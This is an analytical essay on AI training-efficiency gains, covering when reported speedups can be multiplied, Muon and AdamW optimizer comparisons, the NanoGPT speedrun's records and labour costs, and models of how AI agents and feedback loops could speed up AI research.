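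They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. The components of a modern network suit each other, so replacing just one can do more damage than its share of the total gain. Adding components to an old system can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose two changes together double efficiency:

| | Product from adding each alone to the old system | Product from removing each alone from the new system | True total |
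| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either change is enough | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Each change needs the other | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 |

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on every pairing. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 compared with the oldest, and the newest text collection reduced it by a factor of 12.0. The sum of a recipe effect and a text effect explained 88% of the variance in benchmark scores, so Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent.

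Their own figures for compute suggest that the gains interact more than that. Changing the recipe and the texts together gained 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44×. Adding points to a score is equivalent to multiplying compute only if every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

### Gains over weak baselines

Some published gains do not hold up when retested, so they cannot multiply with others. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer in the same code, on a network of about 220 million parameters. Most brought no improvement, and only about five brought a meaningful one. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour and colleagues, 2023) compared optimizers and other efficiency methods on models similar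 to BERT and T5. AdamW remained competitive when properly tuned. The optimizers' ranking could also reverse as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell during training.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the 2021 test on 19 mostly newer changes, using networks with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unchanged network three times to see how much its benchmark average varied by chance. Six changes seemed to help, but only two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 19 useless changes would have a 62% chance of producing at least one apparent success. One of the two made training break down at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. They used the same settings throughout, so some changes might do better with settings tuned for them.

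A poorly tuned baseline can account for a large speedup by itself. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) changed only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe and trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. Many papers on new optimizers had claimed a speedup of about that size over AdamW.

In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a variant of Muon that weakens weight decay, the slight shrinking of parameters at every step, towards the end of training. The variant reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings, but by a factor of only 1.03 after Xin tuned each version separately. The small remaining advantage in loss grew as the model went from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, although the results for the larger sizes come from single runs.

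### Optimizers on larger models

Wen, Hall and colleagues compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer extensively on the smaller models and extrapolated the best settings to the largest. They calculated each optimizer's speedup by estimating how much training data AdamW would need to reach the same final loss, then dividing that by the amount the optimizer had used. No speedup exceeded 1.4×. Muon's fell from 1.4× on the smallest models to 1.1× on the largest, where Muon no longer improved the average benchmark score. From their fitted curves, they predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

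Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute such declines mainly to poor settings for the larger models. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by explicit rules as the network grew, Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Its advantage at the largest size fell below 1.1× when they instead scaled both settings by a rule that suits AdamW. Small errors matter because loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

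A follow-up with the same lead author, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), also recovered part of the lost advantage by introducing Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each parameter matrix and of each update fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon alone was about 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW, while Muon with Hyperball was 1.2 to 1.3 times as efficient, and the advantage grew with longer training. In a run with 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball reached a lower loss than AdamW, although the settings for both were chosen by hand.

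The same work includes a case where gains don't multiply. In a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time, AdamW needed 5,625 steps. Hyperball reduced this to 4,875 (1.15×) and Muon to 3,325 (1.69×). If these gains multiplied, using both would take about 2,880 steps (1.95×), but Muon with Hyperball still took 3,325 in this small run and ended at only a slightly lower loss. At 1.2 billion parameters, however, Hyperball added roughly 10–20% on top of Muon.

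Muon's slower steps can also cancel its advantage. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on generative models of the kind used for images, at four sizes from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. For most of training, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps. But over part of the run, AdamW reached the same losses in less time at all four sizes.

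A lower pretraining loss may also not lead to a better model after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon at a lower ratio of training tokens to parameters.

### Small-scale discoveries in very large models

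Muon is nevertheless a good example of a small-scale discovery that spread to very large models. Keller Jordan, who founded the NanoGPT speedrun, published Muon with colleagues in 2024. Kimi K2 used a variant of it and, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss. DeepSeek-V4 also used Muon, as did Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2.

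This shows that developers of very large models considered Muon worth using, but not how much compute it saved them. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 uses a more accurate version of Muon's central calculation, though the version from the NanoGPT experiments remains accurate enough for most layers of much larger models.

Successful transfers are also easier to see than failed ones. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

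### Where the historical gains came from

Some changes improve efficiency more at larger scale. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding other papers' estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data.

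They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. In both cases, the reducible loss (the part that more training can remove) fell as a power of compute C:

LSTM: reducible loss ∝ C^−0.067

Transformer: reducible loss ∝ C^−0.093

Halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM (2^(1/0.067)) and about 1,700 times as much with a Transformer (2^(1/0.093)), so the Transformer's compute advantage grows about 18-fold with each halving. By contrast, the four newer components had almost no effect on the exponent, so their gain stayed about the same at every size tested.

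Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 |
| Other changes, after allowing for interactions | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. The better balance came from the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which increases model size and training text in equal proportion. An earlier rule had put most additional compute into larger models.

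The total is uncertain because it relies on a long extrapolation. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, and the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷, while the 2023 figure is for about 10²². If the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller reduces the total to 485×, and making it 25% larger raises the total to 35,860×.

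Scale-dependence can also make a single discovery look like compounding. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year only because the models get larger, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2×. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns against treating progress as compute multiplied by a single efficiency factor, because some better algorithms help only once there is enough compute to use them.

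### The speedrun as a comparison

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compared these results with the NanoGPT speedrun, which keeps the training data and the target loss fixed. The number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.61 a year from GPT-2 in 2019 to the speedrun records of 2026. The earlier paper implies a factor of 1.58 a year from 2012 to 2023 for models trained with about 10¹⁸ operations.

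The close match is partly a coincidence, because only the older series includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. For 2019–2023, which both series cover, the earlier paper predicts a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. But the speedrun began in 2024, so the 6.77× figure appears to come from applying the average rate for 2019–2026 to years without any records.

Gundlach suggests that some speedrun gains don't transfer to larger models, that contestants have over-optimized for the benchmark, and that the earlier paper missed some innovations. Some tricks, such as a learning rate tuned for one model size, may work only at that size. But the total gains were similar in the small and medium versions of the contest, and only slightly smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model than for the small one.

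### How much is better data?

That comparison leaves out better training texts. In *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress", because much of it comes from better data.

Ho finds this plausible because model designs have changed too little to explain the fastest estimates. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Training on the output of a larger model can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used for BERT itself. Ho concludes that data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter, but is not sure that either fully explains the numbers.

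Patel and Han's figures of 12.0× for data and 3.7× for model recipes support the data explanation, at least for small models. Patel and Han caution that large models may depend less on carefully selected text, and that new model designs mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible. The results also depend on the benchmark. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, code and patents, did worse than a much smaller collection of web pages, perhaps because the test questions were mostly about ordinary English text.

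Gundlach separates data quality from how developers used the data. A recent reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original on one benchmark with about a tenth of the training tokens. But the original had probably repeated a small dataset many times, so part of the saving came from using more varied text. Gundlach guesses that better quality, with the amount of text held fixed, contributed 2–4×. Gundlach also credits Steven Byrnes with the point that the value of data may differ greatly between general text prediction and specialized tests, and finds the data explanation more convincing for specialized tests.

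These results conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues start from LSTMs, extrapolate to large models and leave gains from better data out of their main total. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and test small models on different data. Architecture can therefore account for a large share of the gains in the first study and data for a large share in the second.

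### When to multiply reported gains

Multiplying successive gains on the same job is safe, as in Dao's training runs with FlashAttention. Applying the product to a larger model also requires evidence that the gains persist at that size.

Testing two changes separately can be enough for a rough estimate of their combined gain if they affect different factors of training time. A kernel that shortens every step by 10% and an optimizer that needs 20% fewer steps should together cut training time to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the original, provided the optimizer doesn't make each step longer. The gains from two optimizer changes are much less likely to multiply, as Muon and Hyperball show.

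Multiplying headline gains can greatly overstate the combined gain. The developers of Kimi K2 reported a 2× gain for Muon over AdamW, and the variant in Xin's test first seemed to add 1.52×, which would give 3.04× together. The tuned results were 1.1× and 1.03×, which multiply to 1.13×. Even that figure combines results from two very different models, one with 1.2 billion parameters and the other with 1.9 million active parameters. A more reliable estimate would come from training models of several sizes with the complete old and new recipes, both well tuned, and checking whether the gain changes as the models grow.

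## What each further percent costs: the NanoGPT speedrun

Gains in training efficiency can slow even when no part of the run is close to a limit. Engineers usually try the most promising ideas first, so later ideas may save less time or take longer to find. To tell whether this is happening, we need to know both the size of each gain and how much work it took. The NanoGPT speedrun is one of the few cases where anyone has estimated both.

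### The Jones equation

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, describes the cost of progress with an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

A is efficiency, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If β = 0, efficiency compounds: a team of constant size improves it by the same percentage every month. If β is positive, the same team's percentage gains shrink as efficiency rises, because each doubling of efficiency multiplies the research effort needed for the next 1% by 2^β.

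Suppose a team takes one year to double efficiency for the first time. Its later doublings would take this many years:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for a 16× gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| β = 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 |

A positive β slows progress, but efficiency still has no upper limit, so this is not saturation in the strict sense. A growing team can make up for the slowdown. With β = 1, the team has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep its percentage gains constant.

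### The rules and the first eight months

Contestants must train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100s. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 1 in 27. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes in May 2024.

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lets contestants change almost anything except the streams of training and validation text. Results vary between runs, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target (p < 0.01). Time spent compiling the code, about five minutes in early 2025, is not counted. Machines differ in speed, so contestants rerun the old record on their own machine, measure how many seconds they saved, and subtract that from the old record's official time.

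These were some of the main early records, each with its speedup over the one just before it:

| Record | Date | Main change | Minutes | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | May 2024 | Karpathy's baseline | 45 | |
| 2 | June 2024 | Better learning rate and position encoding | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | October 2024 | Muon | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 5 | October 2024 | Several newer design choices | 15.2 | 1.47 |
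| 9 | November 2024 | Extra connections between layers | 8.2 | 1.32 |
| 12 | November 2024 | FlexAttention | 5.03 | 1.43 |
| 21 | January 2025 | Smaller batches | 2.93 | 1.02 |

FlexAttention is a PyTorch tool for writing efficient attention patterns. It let contestants replace dense attention over 1,024 tokens with sparser patterns over sequences of about 64,000.

The total speedup by January 2025 was about 15×. Karpathy's run had used 10 billion tokens, and the record run used 0.73 billion, about 14 times fewer. The number of tokens processed per second had therefore risen by only about 10%. Contestants made the code faster, but they also added features that made each token take longer to process, which offset most of that gain. Almost all of the net speedup came from data efficiency, which the hardware ceiling does not limit.

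### A stall that ended

The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025. A change in the timing rules had added about four seconds, and the next three improvements cut the time by only 0.8%, 0.4% and 0.4%.

Over the following three months, the time fell by another 20%, to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post by one of the main contributors, lists 16 changes with rough estimates of the time each one saved, none above 4 seconds. Ten changes to the network or training method saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved about 9.

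The changes had little in common. One gave each GPU the beginnings of at least 16 different documents per step, so a single long document couldn't dominate the gradient. Another computed only half of a symmetric matrix and copied the rest. A third made the code run faster by changing the number of certain scaling parameters from 64, though the contributor doesn't fully understand why this helped.

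The contributor recommends studying the model's behavior for ideas rather than relying on published papers, which other contestants have also read. For example, attention heads often learn to attend only to the previous token, which uses a lot of compute to get that information. The "smear" change mixes a little of the previous token into each token directly.

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup over the baseline. One reader commented that the contest had seemed saturated after its first 15-fold improvement.

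### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026, METR classified all 77 records with the help of an AI coding tool. Ideas that contestants took directly from a paper or software library gave a combined speedup of 6.7×, ideas they adapted substantially gave 3.0×, and ideas invented for the speedrun gave 1.6×. These factors multiply to roughly the full 31× speedup. Measured in doublings, more than half of the speedup came from ideas taken directly.

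Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention. After that, a third were.

METR also judged how obvious each idea was. Shallow changes, such as upgrading PyTorch, and moderately difficult ones together sped up training about 21×, which leaves about 1.5× for deeper ideas. Deep ideas appeared throughout the contest, and some, such as paired-head attention, came late. The focus moved from the network's architecture to attention and parallel computing, and later more towards optimizers and kernels.

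Sorting ideas into these categories takes judgment, and each idea gets credit only for its immediate effect on the record. Muon counts as an invention, but improvements to it may fall into other categories.

### The price of one percent

In July 2026, METR estimated how much human work the records had taken. It interviewed two contributors, who had set 25 of the 82 records by then, and asked about six of those records in detail:

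| Record | Change | Time saved | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | Smear | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | More accurate calculation in Muon | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | More selective weight decay | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | Batch size that changes during training | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | Predicting several tokens at once | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | Paired-head attention | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
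| Total | | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

For the other records, METR asked a language model, Opus 4.6, to estimate the work from the code changes, discussions and timing logs. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%. On the six records above, the contributors' total hours were 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

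By this estimate, the contest had taken about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000, by April 2026. The first $50,000 paid for progress up to about record 19, at roughly $200 per 1%. The other $200,000 paid for a further 57% cut in training time, which equals 84 successive cuts of 1% at about $2,400 each.

The cost per 1% showed no clear trend as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes. Speed doubled while the cost stayed about the same, so 2^β ≈ 1 and β ≈ 0.

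The whole history gives a very different β of about 1.9, which is the value required for total effort to have grown fivefold after record 19 while speed grew 2.3-fold. But with that β, the effort needed for a further 1% would have almost quadrupled between 3 and 1.5 minutes, so no single β fits both periods.

A better explanation for the jump from $200 to $2,500 is that contestants had fewer good ideas left to borrow. By the language model's estimates, a borrowed idea took about 2 hours per 1%, and an invented one about eight times as long. The early price was also artificially low because it left out the work of the researchers who developed the borrowed ideas.

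### How strong is the evidence for a flat price?

The average cost of 1% is uncertain, ranging from about $1,600 to $3,900, because the 95% confidence interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62. One contributor had also spent about 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas in general. Spread over 18 records, that is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that interviewees reported for the work itself.

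Errors of this kind don't affect β if they stay the same over time. β depends on whether the cost per 1% rose, which can't be determined from the interviews. The six records cover only a 1.4-fold increase in speed, over which a β of 0.5 would raise the cost by about 19%. The cost per 1% varied 14-fold among the records, too much for a rise of that size to be visible.

The language model's estimates cover more records but have a more serious weakness. Both contributors said that most of their time went into failed ideas, which often leave no trace in the submitted code. The changing batch size took its contributor 40 hours, including a lot of reading and experiments, while the model estimated about 7. If failures became more common over time, the model's estimates of the hours needed for each further percent could easily stay flat while the actual hours rose. METR itself calls this part of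 the evidence very weak.

Much of the work behind a record can go unseen. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen approaches and got one record, which cut the time from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds in May 2026. The successful change took about 15 lines of code. It removes from each token's attention output some of the information the token already carries, and each attention head learns how much to remove.

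This improved the loss enough for the students to shorten training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. On their development machine, dropping those 30 steps without the change saved 1.64 seconds, but the model missed the target loss. With the change, the model met the target, but the extra computation added back about two thirds of that time.

Many of the failed ideas were replacements for existing parts. Several alternative optimizers needed more than the roughly 1,500 available steps to become effective. Starting with shorter sequences made the steps faster, but recompiling the code at each change of length took more time than this saved. djdumpling concludes that a replacement has to beat a part that others have tuned for months, while an addition only has to help. This is a plausible reason for β to be positive, at least for improvements to existing parts.

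Better tools could also be masking a positive β. The interviewees said ideas were getting harder to find, but their intuition and experimental setups had improved, and the two effects roughly canceled out. The students also used language models to look for ideas. If an hour of work achieves more than it used to, but each further percent still takes the same number of hours, the problem has become harder. METR doubts that the number of hours would stay flat over a wider range.

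### Do the records follow a flattening curve?

The record times also allow a more pessimistic reading. On a graph with logarithmic scales for both training time and record number, they look roughly like two straight lines, with a flatter one after FlexAttention. A straight line on such a graph is a power law:

time ∝ (record number)^(−k)

If k is ½, for example, it takes four times as many records to halve the time. Each new record would then save a smaller percentage than the one before, on average.

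Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists every record time since January 2025, which makes it possible to check this. The table combines that list with Jordan's earlier times:

| Records | Time | Total speedup | Average time saved per record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–21 | 45 minutes to 176 seconds | 15.3 | 12.8% |
| 22–49 | 180.8 to 128.8 seconds | 1.40 | 1.2% |
| 50–77 | 128.8 to 86.1 seconds | 1.50 | 1.4% |
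| The next 14 | 86.1 to 67.6 seconds | 1.27 | 1.7% |

Under a power law, whatever the value of k, records 50–77 should have reduced the logarithm of training time by only 53% as much as records 22–49 did. They actually reduced it by 19% more than those earlier records. The gains per record fell sharply once, around the beginning of 2025, and have not kept shrinking since.

The average gain per record could hold steady even if each record took more and more work. The significance test makes very small gains hard to submit on their own, but contestants can combine several of them into one record.

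### From 67.6 seconds to 6.7

The two latest records on Brunborg's list are far larger improvements than the ones before them. The first combined many changes, including a less compute-intensive loss calculation early in training and a large table of short token sequences, and cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. The second, which Brunborg announced on October 28, 2026, cut it to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the original 45 minutes.

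Brunborg noticed that the CPUs were mostly idle during training and used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with text that repeats occasionally, such as stock phrases and quotations. On some passages that appear only one to five times in the table's source text, they cut the loss from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19.

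At 16 hours per 1%, a speedup from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds would take about 2,800 hours, more than METR's estimate for the contest's first two years. Unless Brunborg worked on it full-time for well over a year, each 1% took much less work than before. A smooth equation with a fixed β does not describe such a jump well.

It is debatable whether this is still the same task. Jordan's definition of the goal allows any valid probability model that predicts the validation text well enough, which can include a network with a lookup table. But the table draws on 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the whole three-minute run used. The hints make it much quicker to reach a loss of 3.28, which is different from making the network itself learn faster.

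Records with smaller gains also depend on the details of the target. One saved 0.4% by ruling out impossible next tokens during validation, and another saved 0.6% by adjusting a limit to match the number of documents typically in a FineWeb batch. The original model has only 124 million parameters, so gains may not carry over to much larger models, although Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says that many improvements to the training project nanochat came from the speedrun.

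### Searching many parts at once

Individual parts of the speedrun show saturation. Muon first cut the training time by 21%, an improved version saved another 10%, and dividing its extra work among the GPUs saved 14%. Since July 2025, no record that mainly changed Muon has saved as much as 2%.

The total kept improving because contestants could move on to other parts of the training run. They can change the architecture, optimizer, number formats, communication and kernels, whereas each version of FlashAttention had to compute the same function.

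But a broad search can produce steady gains for a long time and still have a limit. Suppose there are ten independent parts, and each can yield successive gains that start at 4% and halve each time. Working on only one part can never gain more than about 8%. A team that always takes the largest remaining gain across all ten parts first makes ten improvements of 4%, which looks like compounding, and then ten of 2%, and so on. Its total speedup approaches about 2.2×. The steady gains between 3 and 1.5 minutes are consistent with both this pattern and β = 0.

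Whether the limit holds depends on whether people keep finding new parts to improve. They sometimes do, as with tables of token sequences. The first of these, in record 62, looked up extra values for each pair of neighboring tokens and saved 5.3%. Follow-up changes saved 0.3% to 1.8%, so the gains from these tables seemed to be running out too. Then a much larger table contributed to the 41% cut, and Brunborg's hints brought the 83% cut.

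A second contest shows how much a broad search can gain from a new baseline. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a speedrun for a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. Contestants cut its training time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, a speedup of 81×, by using 22 times fewer artificial datasets and spending about 3.7 times less time on each. This resembles the early NanoGPT records, when contestants could still import many known improvements, so it is weak evidence of how hard later gains will be.

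## One-time step, repeated steps or a faster rate

AI agents could deliver one batch of improvements, deliver another batch with each new model, or make all later progress faster. On a graph of efficiency over time with a logarithmic efficiency axis, steady compounding is a straight line. A one-time step shifts the line up without changing its slope, while a faster rate makes it steeper.

Suppose efficiency triples every year. A one-time 1.3× step is worth log 1.3 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.24 years of ordinary progress, or about three months, and this lead never grows. If progress instead becomes 1.3 times as fast, efficiency rises by a factor of 3^1.3 ≈ 4.2 a year. After two years it is 3^0.6 ≈ 1.9 times what it would otherwise have been.

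| Efficiency after | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help from AI | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| One 1.3× step at the start | 3.9 | 11.7 | 105 |
| Progress 1.3 times as fast | 4.2 | 17.4 | 303 |
| A 1.3× step every six months | 5.1 | 25.7 | 661 |

The single step stays ahead of the faster rate for the first nine or ten months, so a short record isn't enough to tell them apart. Repeated steps are even harder to distinguish from a faster rate, because a 1.3× gain every six months has the same average slope as progress that is about 1.5 times as fast. The difference would appear only if new models stopped arriving, or if each one brought a smaller gain than the last.

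### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why agents might produce steps. They treat the possible improvements to a program as apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them. Agents pick faster, but they can reach only the lowest share λ. If people spend h on human work and a on agents, then

share left = λ × e^(−h − s × a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

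Here, s is how many times faster agents find the improvements within their reach. One unit of work is the amount humans need to find 63% of the remaining improvements.

Take λ = 0.5 and agents that are ten times as fast:

| Spending | Found by humans alone | Found by agents alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
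| 2 | 86% | 50% |

The agents lead at first but stall at half. Humans overtake them when e^(−h) falls to ½, at h = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The cheapest plan is to start with agents and switch to humans well before the agents stall. After 0.22 units of spending, the agents have found 44% of all improvements and can still find another 5.6% of the total. Humans could find any of the remaining 55.6%, but they work at a tenth of the agents' speed, so at this point both would find new improvements at the same rate. After that, humans find more per unit of spending.

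A second run of the agents therefore achieves little. Spending another 0.22 units on agents would find 5% of the improvements, while spending the same amount on humans would find 11%. So an agent's measured ability depends on who has worked on the code before. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents in spring 2026 at between a week and a month of professional work, but running the agent twice does not double that value.

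Human progress afterwards continues at its old rate. With one more unit of work, humans still find 63% of what is left, so 20% remains instead of the 37% that humans alone would have left. The ratio between those two figures, 1.8, stays the same however long the humans continue, so the lines with and without agents are parallel on a logarithmic plot of the share left.

The next jump comes with a better model. Suppose the old agents have found every improvement they can, and a new model raises the share of improvements that agents can find from 50% to 60%. The new model can find a fifth of the remaining improvements, regardless of what humans have found in the meantime, and then it finds no more.

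Agents can also improve on the best human code. If they start after one unit of human work, they can find at most half of the remaining 37% of improvements. That is less than they would find in untouched code, but it would leave only 18% unfound, and agents working alone could never get the remainder that low.

### What happens if the assumptions change

With a fixed stock of apples, human progress saturates as well. Cunningham and Shetty avoid this in another version, which converts apples into efficiency through the Jones equation:

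efficiency ∝ (ln(1 ÷ share left))^(1/β)

With humans alone, ln(1 ÷ share left) equals h, so efficiency can grow without limit. Agents with λ = 0.5 add at most ln 2 = 0.69 to h, as much as 0.69 units of human work would. Because this maximum is fixed, the percentage gain from agents shrinks as the code matures. With β = 1, agents raise efficiency by at most 69% if humans have put in one unit of work and 7% if humans have put in ten.

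In the model, discoveries also create no room for further improvements, but in the history of training code they have. New chips made attention kernels worth rewriting, and once FlashAttention had reduced attention's memory use, the loss layer became the next target. In the speedrun, two follow-ups to Muon together cut the training time by 23%, slightly more than Muon itself had. If every 1% that humans gain put a further 0.3% within the agents' reach, the agents would multiply the rate of progress by 1.3 for as long as humans kept making gains, even though the agents would still find only the easy improvements.

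Cunningham and Shetty mention other simplifying assumptions: finding one improvement gives no hint about where to look next, and experiments cost nothing. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that they treat agent labor as abundant. If the number of chips is fixed, agents that can do more kinds of work have to spread the same computing time over more tasks.

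The most important simplification is probably the assumption that agents don't help humans. In practice, researchers use AI for much of their own work, which Cunningham and Shetty deliberately leave out.

### AI that speeds up or replaces researchers

If AI makes every researcher more productive, it helps them find the hard improvements as well as the easy ones. In the Jones equation, this higher productivity raises research effort R, and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to R.

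Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the size of this effect at Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI speeds up nothing else, Kwa's simplest model gives a productivity gain of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8×. If AI also writes longer code for the same purpose and helps less with important code, the estimate falls to 1.8–2.1×. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modeling and the conclusion.

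Research also needs computing power, so progress speeds up by less than labor grows. Under a formula that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, a 2.8× gain in labor makes research about 1.8 times as fast if compute stays the same. If β is 0, as the steady effort needed for speedrun gains between 3 and 1.5 minutes suggested, the speedup lasts, and efficiency that had tripled each year would grow about sevenfold each year.

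The effect could be much larger if AI did all of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the computing power used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. As a rough guess, full automation might shorten the doubling time of AI software efficiency from six months to one or two months. Such a system would not be limited to easy gains, because by assumption it can do everything the human researchers could.

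A one-time rise in productivity raises the rate permanently only if β is 0. Suppose β = 1 and research effort triples every year, which makes efficiency triple every year too. AI then doubles every researcher's output. Efficiency at first grows twice as fast, but researchers also reach the harder improvements sooner, so growth slows back toward its original rate. Efficiency is 1.67 times what it would have been after one year and 1.89 times after two, and the lead never exceeds 2×, or about eight months of progress. The doubling therefore produces a one-time step in efficiency, and for any positive β the size of that step is 2^(1/β). When β is positive, a lasting increase in the rate requires AI's contribution to keep growing, which feedback could provide.

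### Gains that cause further gains

One gain in training efficiency can lead to another. When training takes less compute, a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. It can also train better models, which make better agents, and more efficient models allow more agents to run at once.

Measure gains in doublings, so that successive gains add up, and suppose each gain causes a next one k times its size. A first gain g then leads to a total of

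g × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = g ÷ (1 − k) for k < 1

With k = 0.5, a first gain of a tenth of a doubling (7%) grows to two tenths in total (15%). With k = 0.9, it grows to a whole doubling. With k = 1, it leads to an endless series of equal gains, and with k above 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

Even weak feedback can multiply the rate of progress while humans keep supplying new gains, because it enlarges each gain by the same factor. A k of 0.23 makes progress 1.3 times as fast. The acceleration depends on the gains humans supply if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is above 1.

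*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the strength of this loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures a model's general ability. A 10% gain in training efficiency adds about 0.6 points to the index. If a 1% increase in research effort eventually yields a 1% gain in efficiency, the loop sustains itself when each added point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic engineers reported a 4× productivity gain from AI, and the index had risen by 16 points since the company launched its coding agent in early 2025. This implies a 9% gain per point, or a k of about 0.56, which would multiply each outside gain by 2.3. The 4× figure is probably too high. If the true gain were 2×, k would be 0.28 and the multiplier 1.4. But k has probably been rising, since newer models help with more of the research.

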